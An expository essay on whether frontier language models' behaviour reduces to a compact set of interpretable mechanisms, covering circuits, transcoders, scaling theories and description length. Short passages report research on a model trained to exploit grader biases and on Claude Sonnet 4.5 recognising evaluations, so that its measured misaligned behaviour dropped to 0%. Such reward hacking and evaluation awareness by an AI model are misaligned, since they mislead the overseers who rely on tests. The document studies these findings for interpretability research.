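# Can the behaviour of frontier language models be described by a compact set of mechanisms?

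## What a compact mechanistic description would be

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. People design the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until the predictions are good, but nobody writes down what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by taking trained networks apart and testing what each part contributes. A mechanism is a part that does an identifiable job and causally affects the output. It is an open question whether a manageable set of mechanisms accounts for the behaviour of frontier models, the most capable of their day, or whether that behaviour consists of many special cases with no short summary.

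Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the whole sentence during training, or it could work out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model used both routes at once. In one, internal signals for Dallas activated signals for Texas, which combined with signals for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other went directly from Dallas to Austin.

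They then checked this by changing the signals inside the model. When they suppressed the Dallas signals, the Texas signals weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the signals that promote naming a capital, it produced words that are not capitals. When they replaced the Texas signals with California signals, which they had found by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento".

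A short, true account of this completion would fit in a couple of lines. It would list the signals involved and the links between them, include both the shortcut and the two-step route, and predict the effects of interference. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that such accounts simplify heavily, and that the model's mechanisms can apparently "only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". People disagree about whether the short account or the large graph is the better guide to the rest of the model's behaviour.

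### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. Every layer adds something to that list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and for layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

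Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies information from them in those proportions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, passing its list of numbers through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

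Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input, so the Texas signals above were activations. The distinction affects how compact a description can be, because a whole-model description, which covers everything the network does on all inputs, has to explain the weights, while a per-input description only has to explain one set of activations.

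### Features, circuits and how to test them

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead of describing a network neuron by neuron. A feature is a property of the input, such as "Texas", that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in activation space. The usual explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a two-dimensional plane can hold three features along directions 120 degrees apart, and they interfere little as long as they seldom occur together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, since neurons that respond to unrelated things can also arise without it.

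A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that separates features by rewriting activations as a few active entries, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. The activations at "Dallas" might become one latent for the city, one for Texas and a few dozen others. A transcoder instead takes a layer's input and imitates the layer's output using sparse latents, so a single latent might activate at "Dallas" and write "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent takes its input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Theirs had 30 million latents, and the "signals" in the Dallas example were groups of these.

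A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. For example, even a tiny transformer can use two attention heads to predict "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The earlier head marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of "Sally" is marked "preceded by Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the later head finds the position with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict the token there.

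Ablation means removing or neutralising a part of the model to see how the output changes. If someone replaces the earlier head's output with its average over many texts and the model no longer predicts "Sally", the circuit needed that head.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches the computation the network really performs. In practice researchers usually score something weaker, namely whether the circuit on its own preserves the output. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula:

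$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the output favours the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the margin for "Austin" is 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty circuit and 3 in the circuit, the score is 0.75.

The number can exceed 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of Qwen and Llama models, reports a set of 189 attention heads that did better alone, at the position where the answer appears, than the intact network. Almost none of the heads it tested mattered much individually, so parts can be sufficient together without each being necessary. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and that circuits are rarely sparse,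 necessary and sufficient at once.

A description can also score highly and still be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy logical network with a known circuit. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step links, and its outputs still matched the network's. The same error in the Dallas case would omit Texas and leave only direct links to "Austin". The California swap is evidence against such an error there, because Lindsey and colleagues performed it on the original model rather than on its stand-in.

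### Four senses of "compact"

In the most demanding sense, a compact mechanistic description is a short program for the whole model. Small networks sometimes have one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The method treats numbers as angles. To add $a$ and $b$ with wrap-around at $P$, the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by a sum of terms of the form $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/P)$ for a few whole numbers $k$, and all the terms peak together only at the right $c$. This formula covers every input to the network, but nobody has a comparable description of a large language model.

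A weaker demand is a short account of how the model handles each single input. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the smallest set of connections that would reproduce a model's answer to one question. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, 1.3% of the connections recovered on average about 60% of the performance on a question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured this with a revised faithfulness score, which stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, because the usual formula gave values such as 2.15 and −1.57 on single questions. The model has 386,713 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers, so 1.3% is still about 5,000, a long list for a person to understand.

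How short a per-input account can be depends on how much it leaves out. In *Circuit Tracing*, which sets out the method behind the Dallas example, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs of active latents and the links between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they pruned the graphs. For one invented acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 on their measure of completeness, one of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one of 27 nodes scored 0.58, with no natural point at which to stop pruning. One way to weigh the length of an explanation against what it misses is to measure both in bits, as description length does.

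Compactness can also mean a small library of parts that the model reuses across inputs. There is some evidence of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents that help add two numbers in a sum are also active in quite different texts that require addition, and some mechanisms are shared across several languages. But when Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", they found no latent that was active on all twelve. Each latent was active on only some of them, and larger dictionaries gave narrower latents, so the apparent size of the library depends partly on the dictionary used to find the latents.

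The last sense ignores the parts altogether. A gas has a pressure that one can predict without following its molecules, and language models have scaling laws, which predict average performance from size, training data and computing power. One well-known form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants fitted to past training runs. This is very compact. It is also useless for explaining why the model answered "Austin", and it names no mechanism that anyone could test or remove.

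A model can be compact in one of these senses and not in another. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million latents were active on an average token, or fewer than one in a hundred thousand. The account of any one token is therefore relatively short, but a description of the whole model would have to include all 30 million latents and the connections between them.

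Short accounts of single inputs also don't add up to a short account of the model. Each graph that Ameisen and colleagues build is specific to one prompt. It takes the attention patterns on that prompt as given and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Without those aids, the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same top next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, chosen because the original's top token was correct but did not have very high probability. Connections that hold for all prompts exist in principle, but many of them link latents that never fire together and so have no effect. The connections became readable when the researchers kept only the latents active on two-digit addition, a very small part of what the model does.

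Even one task may need several circuits. Rai and colleagues took four simple tasks, wrote variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. The models were GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

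One of the tasks gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Still, 41% of the connections found in either the first-object or the eighth-object circuit were in both, and the share was 60–76% for neighbouring positions. The circuits seem to share some parts but not a single procedure, so this result doesn't count simply for or against compactness.

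### What "frontier" adds

Most of this evidence comes from models far from the frontier. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that detailed work has concentrated on small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls extending the work to frontier models the field's central open question. Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was a lightweight one from 2024, and they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

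Model size is the most obvious obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model of 9 billion parameters takes roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable at frontier scale. Many newer models also split their MLP layers into hundreds of "experts" and use only a few for each token. An intervention at one layer can change which experts later layers use, which makes its effects harder to trace.

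Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well with some grader. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that had been deliberately trained to satisfy the known biases of such graders, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. The training produced both a fairly general mechanism and one specific to recipes. Latents for the graders' biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. But when the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, separate pathways tied to recipes contributed most to that answer. Suppressing the general latents still changed the answer to "vegetables".

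The length of models' outputs also makes their behaviour harder to describe compactly. Many models now produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, but an answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning depends on 5,000 such choices. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things that remain hard to summarise.

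Interpretability researchers fall roughly into two camps. The ambitious camp, whose case Leo Gao makes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), wants to understand networks completely. The pragmatic camp wants partial understanding sufficient for particular jobs, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour.

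## Arguments that the computation cannot be shortened

The two camps disagree about priorities and about whether anyone could fully understand a large model, even with unlimited patience. Sceptics have given several separate reasons for doubt, some much stronger than others.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that nobody can predict certain systems except by running them, a property he calls computational irreducibility. His standard examples are cellular automata. A simple one is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, each according to its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. With black as 1 and white as 0, the automaton known as Rule 30 follows the formula

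$$\text{next} = \text{left} \oplus (\text{centre} \lor \text{right}),$$

where $\lor$ gives 1 if at least one input is 1 and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one is. From a single black cell the pattern quickly becomes irregular, and the middle column looks like a series of coin flips. In Wolfram's view, anyone who wants the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row has to compute the rows before it.

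Leaving the centre cell out of the formula gives Rule 90, which does have a shortcut. If the first row again has one black cell, the cell $x$ places from the middle in row $t$ (with $t+x$ even) is black exactly when the binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{(t+x)/2}$ is odd. Checking this only requires comparing the binary digits of $t$ and $(t+x)/2$, which have at most 20 digits each in the millionth row.

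*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022, applied the idea to AI. It borrows a definition from the ecologists Beckage and colleagues, who argue that the future states of many ecosystems cannot be predicted by any simplified model. According to the post, an advanced AI system acting in a complicated environment will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the efficient way to learn what the system will do is to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its internal data is no faster. As a warning, the post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, and attributes its failure to irreducibility.

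Rule 30 is an awkward example for this purpose, because its complete description fits on one line. Irreducibility means that predicting distant steps takes a lot of computation, but it does not limit how short a description of the mechanism can be. A model could have a compact description and still behave in ways that people who had read it did not predict. Beckage and colleagues grant something similar about ecosystems, whose behaviour "can often be readily deconstructed and explained in hindsight". The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin" is also an explanation in hindsight.

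The length of the computation also matters. A transformer with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation for each token, whatever the prompt, which is few enough that nobody needs a shortcut. But 5,000 tokens of reasoning take 400,000 rounds, one after another. An agent that runs code or browses the web also takes in results that are not in its weights. The post is about this kind of interaction, and its claim is believable there. Someone who studied only the weights would be unlikely to predict what an agent will do at its thousandth step.

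Most uses of interpretability don't need such predictions, though. Erik, a commenter on the post, pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, without running it, yet anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers found a search through possible moves inside an unfamiliar chess network, plus a score that favours winning positions, they could guess before it had played a game that it plays well. The reply to Erik was that coarse predictions are possible but would probably take a great deal of luck or time. Another commenter objected that "irreducible" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Interpretability researchers may come to predict new cases well, as chemists do, or badly, as ecologists do, and it is hard to know in advance which.

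The comparison with the Human Brain Project is weaker still. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, pointed out that researchers know a neural network's exact wiring, learning rule and training data, but don't know the equivalents for a brain. They can also record every activation in a network, change any of them precisely and rerun the same network as often as they like. Slow progress on brains could therefore have causes other than irreducibility, though these advantages don't make a network reducible.

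### Weather, cells and minds

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that if frontier models are about as complex as the systems studied in sciences such as meteorology and psychology, there is little reason to expect the models' reasoning to break down into steps a person could follow. These complex systems have huge numbers of parts joined by weak connections whose effects do not simply add up. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices. A driver may not know why they took one parking space and not the one beside it, because too many small influences contributed.

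They recommend working from the top down. Their preferred method, representation engineering, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. Researchers using this method still look for short descriptions, but they don't assemble them from small parts.

But scientists in the fields they name build mechanistic models as well as studying large-scale patterns. To forecast the weather, meteorologists divide the atmosphere into cells, typically some kilometres wide, and assign each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. They use the physical equations for moving air and heat to compute how neighbouring cells affect one another over the next few minutes, and then repeat the calculation. They use rough formulas to approximate clouds smaller than a cell. This mechanistic model is coarser than one that tracks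 molecules, and it gives useful forecasts about a week ahead.

Biologists have found something closer to circuits in the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genes regulate one another through a few small wiring patterns that occur far more often than they would by chance. In a common version of one pattern, the feed-forward loop, gene A switches on gene B, and gene C switches on only when the products of both are present. B's product takes time to build up, so C responds to a lasting signal from A but not to a brief one. Once biologists understand this pattern, they can recognise it in many places.

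Whether either success carries over to language models depends on what made it possible. Weather models can use coarse cells because mass, energy and momentum are conserved, so averages over a cell follow equations that barely depend on individual molecules. Nobody has found a law that would justify averaging a language model's activations in the same way. Beckage and colleagues doubt that averaging works for most ecosystems either, because local interactions matter too much. A language model may likewise have too many parts to follow one by one, and those parts may be too specialised to average. If so, recurring motifs are a more promising way to simplify the model, and one candidate is the pair of attention heads that completes "Aunt Sally".

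Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep their overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers, and they put the returns from interpretability at roughly nothing.

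That verdict is too harsh. Potts (2025) gives counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method to trace an existing classifier's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, the kind of attention head that finds "Sally", led to improved state space models, an alternative to transformers. However, these are engineering gains, and they are little evidence of how long a full account would be. The Chinchilla result bears more directly on that. If a circuit covers only one format of a task, the other formats need at least some extra parts, much as Rai and colleagues later found in smaller models.

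### Terabytes against a paragraph

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which would mean shrinking it by a factor of more than a billion. If someone could, they add, the model itself might be made far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

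This argument against a one-paragraph explanation of everything is hard to fault, but a description could be much longer than a paragraph and still much shorter than a terabyte. The size of the file is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. For example, the small network that learned modular addition has many thousands of weights, but one formula made of cosines describes what it does.

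A complete description must include the facts the model learned about the world. One sentence might explain how a model looks up the capital of any country, but the list of capitals would be no shorter. A description could therefore need little space for procedures and a lot for facts, and we can't tell from the size of the model file how much of it goes to each.

More seriously, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that compression discards the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those cases. This objection applies to a thousand-page explanation as well as to a paragraph. If a description correctly predicted a model's behaviour on 99.9% of requests, it would still be wrong about a million requests a day on a service that handles a billion, and an attacker would look for them.

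How much this matters depends on whether rare behaviour has rare causes. An unusual request may use the same mechanisms as ordinary ones, in which case a description of those mechanisms covers it. The advice to put chocolate in soup is a mixed case, because the general mechanism explains part of it but leaves much unexplained.

A commenter under Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gave a different form of the size argument, that reality is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind. The commenter then considered a weaker goal, in which a person looks up only the details relevant to a given question. To be certain of an answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it, which again requires knowing the whole model. If the person settles for well-supported answers instead, the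 commenter saw little difference between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability.

This argument is convincing about certainty but less convincing about understanding in general. No programmer holds all of a large operating system in mind, but a team can still work out why it crashed, because its parts have known functions and mostly don't interfere with each other. This may not be true of a neural network's parts. The commenter mentioned self-repair, in which later parts of a network offset the removal of an earlier one, as a reason why even well-supported answers have been hard to get.

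Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but argues that pursuing it is still worth a large bet, partly because researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail. This matters because future systems will probably be very different from current ones. Gao compares the present situation to fixing software with print statements, which reveal a few facts at a time, when a proper debugger would expose several wrong assumptions at once.

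Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress, for example by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and seeing how much its performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room for improvement. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. In models trained to have few non-zero weights, Gao reports circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* adds that larger, sparser models could be more capable and simpler to explain. But researchers built these models to be readable, so they are weak evidence that ordinary models contain equally small circuits.

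In a comment on the same post, a mathematician asked whether every small region of the data might have its own mechanistic explanation, with no global one. If so, the length of a full account would depend on the number of regions.

### A long tail of skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a quantitative theory related to this worry about a long tail, meaning a very large number of rarely used rules that together account for much of the behaviour. It proposes that networks acquire knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, called quanta, and learn the most used ones first. Some quanta are useful on almost every page of text and others on one page in a million. If frequency of use follows a power law, the average error also falls smoothly as a power law, even though each skill appears suddenly.

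To see what this implies for compactness, number the quanta from most to least used, and let the $k$-th account for a share of all uses proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$. Assume that each quantum needs one mechanism. A description that covers only the first $n$ leaves out a share

$$u(n) \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty x^{-(a+1)}\,dx = \frac{n^{-a}}{a},$$

so the uncovered share falls as $n^{-a}$. Halving it requires a larger number $n'$ with $(n'/n)^{-a} = 1/2$, which gives $n' = 2^{1/a}\,n$. At $a = 1$ that is twice as many mechanisms, and at $a = 0.5$ four times as many. At $a = 0.1$ it is 1,024 times as many. In that last case about a thousand mechanisms would cover half of the uses, a million would cover three quarters, and a billion would still leave an eighth uncovered.

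If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $a$ is also the exponent with which error falls as models grow. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated this exponent at about 0.076 in the first large study of scaling in language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found about 0.34, using the formula with a constant $E$ for error that no model can remove. Halving the uncovered share takes about 9,000 times as many mechanisms at the lower value and about eight times as many at the higher one. With 30 million mechanisms, the uncovered share would be around a quarter at the lower value and under 1% at the higher one. The theory can therefore make a compact description look hopeless or fairly promising, depending on how one fits the curve.

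The evidence for the theory is also mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on toy datasets. They then sorted language models' predictions into skills using gradients, which show how each prediction would change the weights. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected power law. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the exponent for network size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

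It is also unclear whether quanta are really units. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built up internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. What appears to be a single new skill may therefore have several internal parts.

A power law in the error also does not imply a power law in skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law without assuming anything about how often skills are used. In its model, a network has to cross barriers to find better algorithms. If the time to cross a barrier of height $b$ grows as $e^b$, and a fraction $e^{-\lambda b}$ of barriers are higher than $b$, then the fraction that take longer than time $t$ to cross is $t^{-\lambda}$.

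Even if there is a long tail of skills, the number of mechanisms could be much smaller, because skills can share parts. For example, with 1,000 cities in 50 states and ten facts about each state, there are 10,000 questions like "what is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model that answers in two steps needs only 1,000 links from cities to states and 500 facts about states. The more direct answers the model also stores, the smaller this saving becomes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has two routes to "Austin", so it may combine the compact two-step method with part of the long tail of stored answers.

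### Partial understanding and high-level laws

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked out the Fourier method in the modular addition network. He once hoped that researchers might understand everything important inside a model. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He said the ambitious approach had not worked out very well, and that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, though he didn't expect any other method to do so either.

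Part of Nanda's reason is that many small influences shape even a simple answer. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up the fact. It probably also becomes more likely to answer "basketball" because of the word "Jordan" alone, and because basketball is a common sport, while something else steers it towards English and away from Chinese. Such influences are heuristics, simple local rules that are right on some inputs and that the model combines with many others. Researchers have also found mixtures of heuristics in arithmetic. Nanda compares a full account of these influences to knowing that someone is speaking 1% faster because they slept half an hour less than usual. He offered the basketball case as an illustration and did not claim to have measured each influence.

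His team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025. The paper lists obstacles including superposition across layers, self-repair, and persistent errors in sparse autoencoders. Models also increasingly sample long outputs and call outside tools, which makes the overall algorithm more complicated. The team does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time, but it wants results within about ten years. Its decision therefore reflects a judgement about the pace of progress as much as about what is possible.

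The team's main example shows that a very incomplete account of a model can be useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. The rate rose to about 8%, even though the researchers had almost no account of the rest of the model.

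In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a compact theory at a different level. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, would use a few large-scale quantities to describe how training proceeds. They compare this to the Reynolds number, which engineers compute from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of a pipe. It predicts whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, although solving for the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult.

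Neural networks already have some laws of this kind. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights downhill on the error surface by an amount proportional to a learning rate $\eta$. If the surface curves upward with curvature $s$ in some direction, a step multiplies the distance from the bottom in that direction by $1 - \eta s$. Once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that compute each step from the whole dataset, networks of quite different designs typically show the largest curvature climbing to about $2/\eta$ and staying near it. Later work explained why training settles there instead of diverging.

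Scaling laws are the best-known example, but Simon, Michaud and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why error falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. Candidate explanations include the structure of tasks, the geometry of the data, superposition, and details of the architecture and training method. The researchers also acknowledge that most large-scale statistics of a network don't follow any simple law, or at least none that anyone has found.

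They do not offer such laws as a substitute for mechanisms. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and physics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. But learning mechanics could test the assumptions behind compact mechanistic descriptions, such as the assumption that only a few features matter for any one input. They leave open whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense, and whether that preference produces sparse features and circuits. If training does favour such functions, a network's shortest description could be far shorter than the list of its weights.

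## Description length as a measure of compactness

To say how much shorter than its weights a network's description could be, researchers need a unit of length. The usual unit is the bit, and the usual way of counting is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form:

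$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state an explanation $M$, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to state what $M$ leaves open about the data $D$. The best explanation has the smallest sum $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$.

Suppose a model answers yes or no to a million requests. Listing the answers takes a million bits. A shorter description is a rule that predicts the answers, together with a list of the requests it gets wrong. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ requests out of $N$, so identifying the $k$ exceptions takes $\log_2\binom{N}{k}$ bits. If the rule takes 2,000 bits to write down and is wrong on 1,000 requests, the exceptions take about 11,400 bits, for a total of about 13,400. A rule that is wrong on only 500 requests needs about 6,200 bits for its exceptions, so it reduces the total if the rule itself is less than about 5,200 bits longer.

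By this measure, a special case from the long tail is worth including if stating it takes less than about ten bits for each exception it removes. A heuristic that takes 200 bits to state and fixes three answers makes the description longer, even if the model really uses it. Over a billion requests, the same heuristic might fix 3,000 answers, and it would then save far more bits than it takes to state.

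Other methods count description length differently. Surprise accounting, for example, also penalizes an explanation for the coincidences it relies on. Prequential coding doesn't require a stated explanation. A learner predicts each item from the ones before it, and the score is its total prediction error. This can show that the data contain regularities without identifying them.

### The shortest possible description

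The ideal version of the measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to the other. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters when describing a whole language model, but it could be longer than the description of a circuit with a dozen parts.

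Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no procedure can find the shortest program for every possible set of data. Researchers can still find upper bounds. The weights file and the code that runs it together give one such bound, which is about 1.1 trillion bits for a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A shorter exact description would lower the bound, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

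*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes Kolmogorov complexity from conciseness, the length in bits of the explanation as stated, and from parsimony, the number of things it mentions. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a circuit of five attention heads sounds parsimonious, but each head in GPT-2 Small has nearly 200,000 weights.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a point-by-point copy. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) applies this idea to grammar in language models by comparing grammatical rules to beliefs. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the brain corresponds to that belief. Yet attributing beliefs to people helps predict what they do. Grammatical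 rules may be real in a language model in the same way, even if the model has no single circuit for each rule. A short description of a model's behaviour may therefore not describe its mechanisms.

### Sparse codes and short codes

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses per token. But fewer active latents can take more bits, because each one costs more to name in a larger dictionary. As an illustration, take two invented dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well:

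| Latents in dictionary ($N$) | Active per token ($k$) | Bits to name them, $\log_2\binom{N}{k}$ | Total with 8 bits per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 50 | 586 | 986 |
| 1,048,576 | 45 | 714 | 1,074 |

The second code is sparser but longer. It would need to have at most 41 active latents to be shorter than the first. These figures also exclude the dictionary, which is 16 times as large in the second case.

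Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used this kind of count to choose between autoencoders. They imagined sending a network's activations to a friend as the active latents for each token, plus a single copy of the decoder that turns latents back into activations. They fixed an acceptable error, trained a range of autoencoders that met it, and rounded the latents' strengths as coarsely as the error allowed. They then kept the autoencoder whose code was shortest on average.

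On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest description length had latents for pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Latents in larger, sparser dictionaries looked more like whole memorised digits, while latents in smaller ones looked more like tiny fragments. A person might also describe a digit by its strokes, so the result is encouraging, though digits are much simpler than text.

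For GPT-2, they used a cruder formula, $k(B+\log_2 N)$, where $k$ is the number of active latents, $N$ is the total number of latents, and $B$ is the number of bits used for each active latent's strength. An existing autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needed 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each. The sparsest possible dictionary would have an entry for every text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. They put its description length at 13,993 bits, although their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the autoencoder's.

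The autoencoder's advantage over the raw activations is less clear, because it captured only 93% of their variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. If a dense code may also lose 7% of the variance, an ideal one needs in theory at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or about 1.9 bits, per activation, which is roughly 1,470 bits in total. Both this figure and the autoencoder's 1,405 bits are upper limits, so the autoencoder's code may not be shorter.

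The autoencoder does offer parts that a person can study one at a time, whereas a zip file is short but can't be read piece by piece. Ayonrinde and colleagues make this a separate requirement, which they call independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader of the 25,000-latent dictionary might have to study more than 300 million pairs.

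Counting bits also helps to decide when to give a combination of properties its own latent. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. With one latent for each property, an average of 0.20 latents are active per token, and specifying which ones takes 0.94 bits. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both properties occur lowers the average to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. If the properties occur together on 9% of tokens, however, the third latent reduces the description length to 0.60 bits. Training for sparsity alone favours the third latent in both cases, which is one source of feature splitting.

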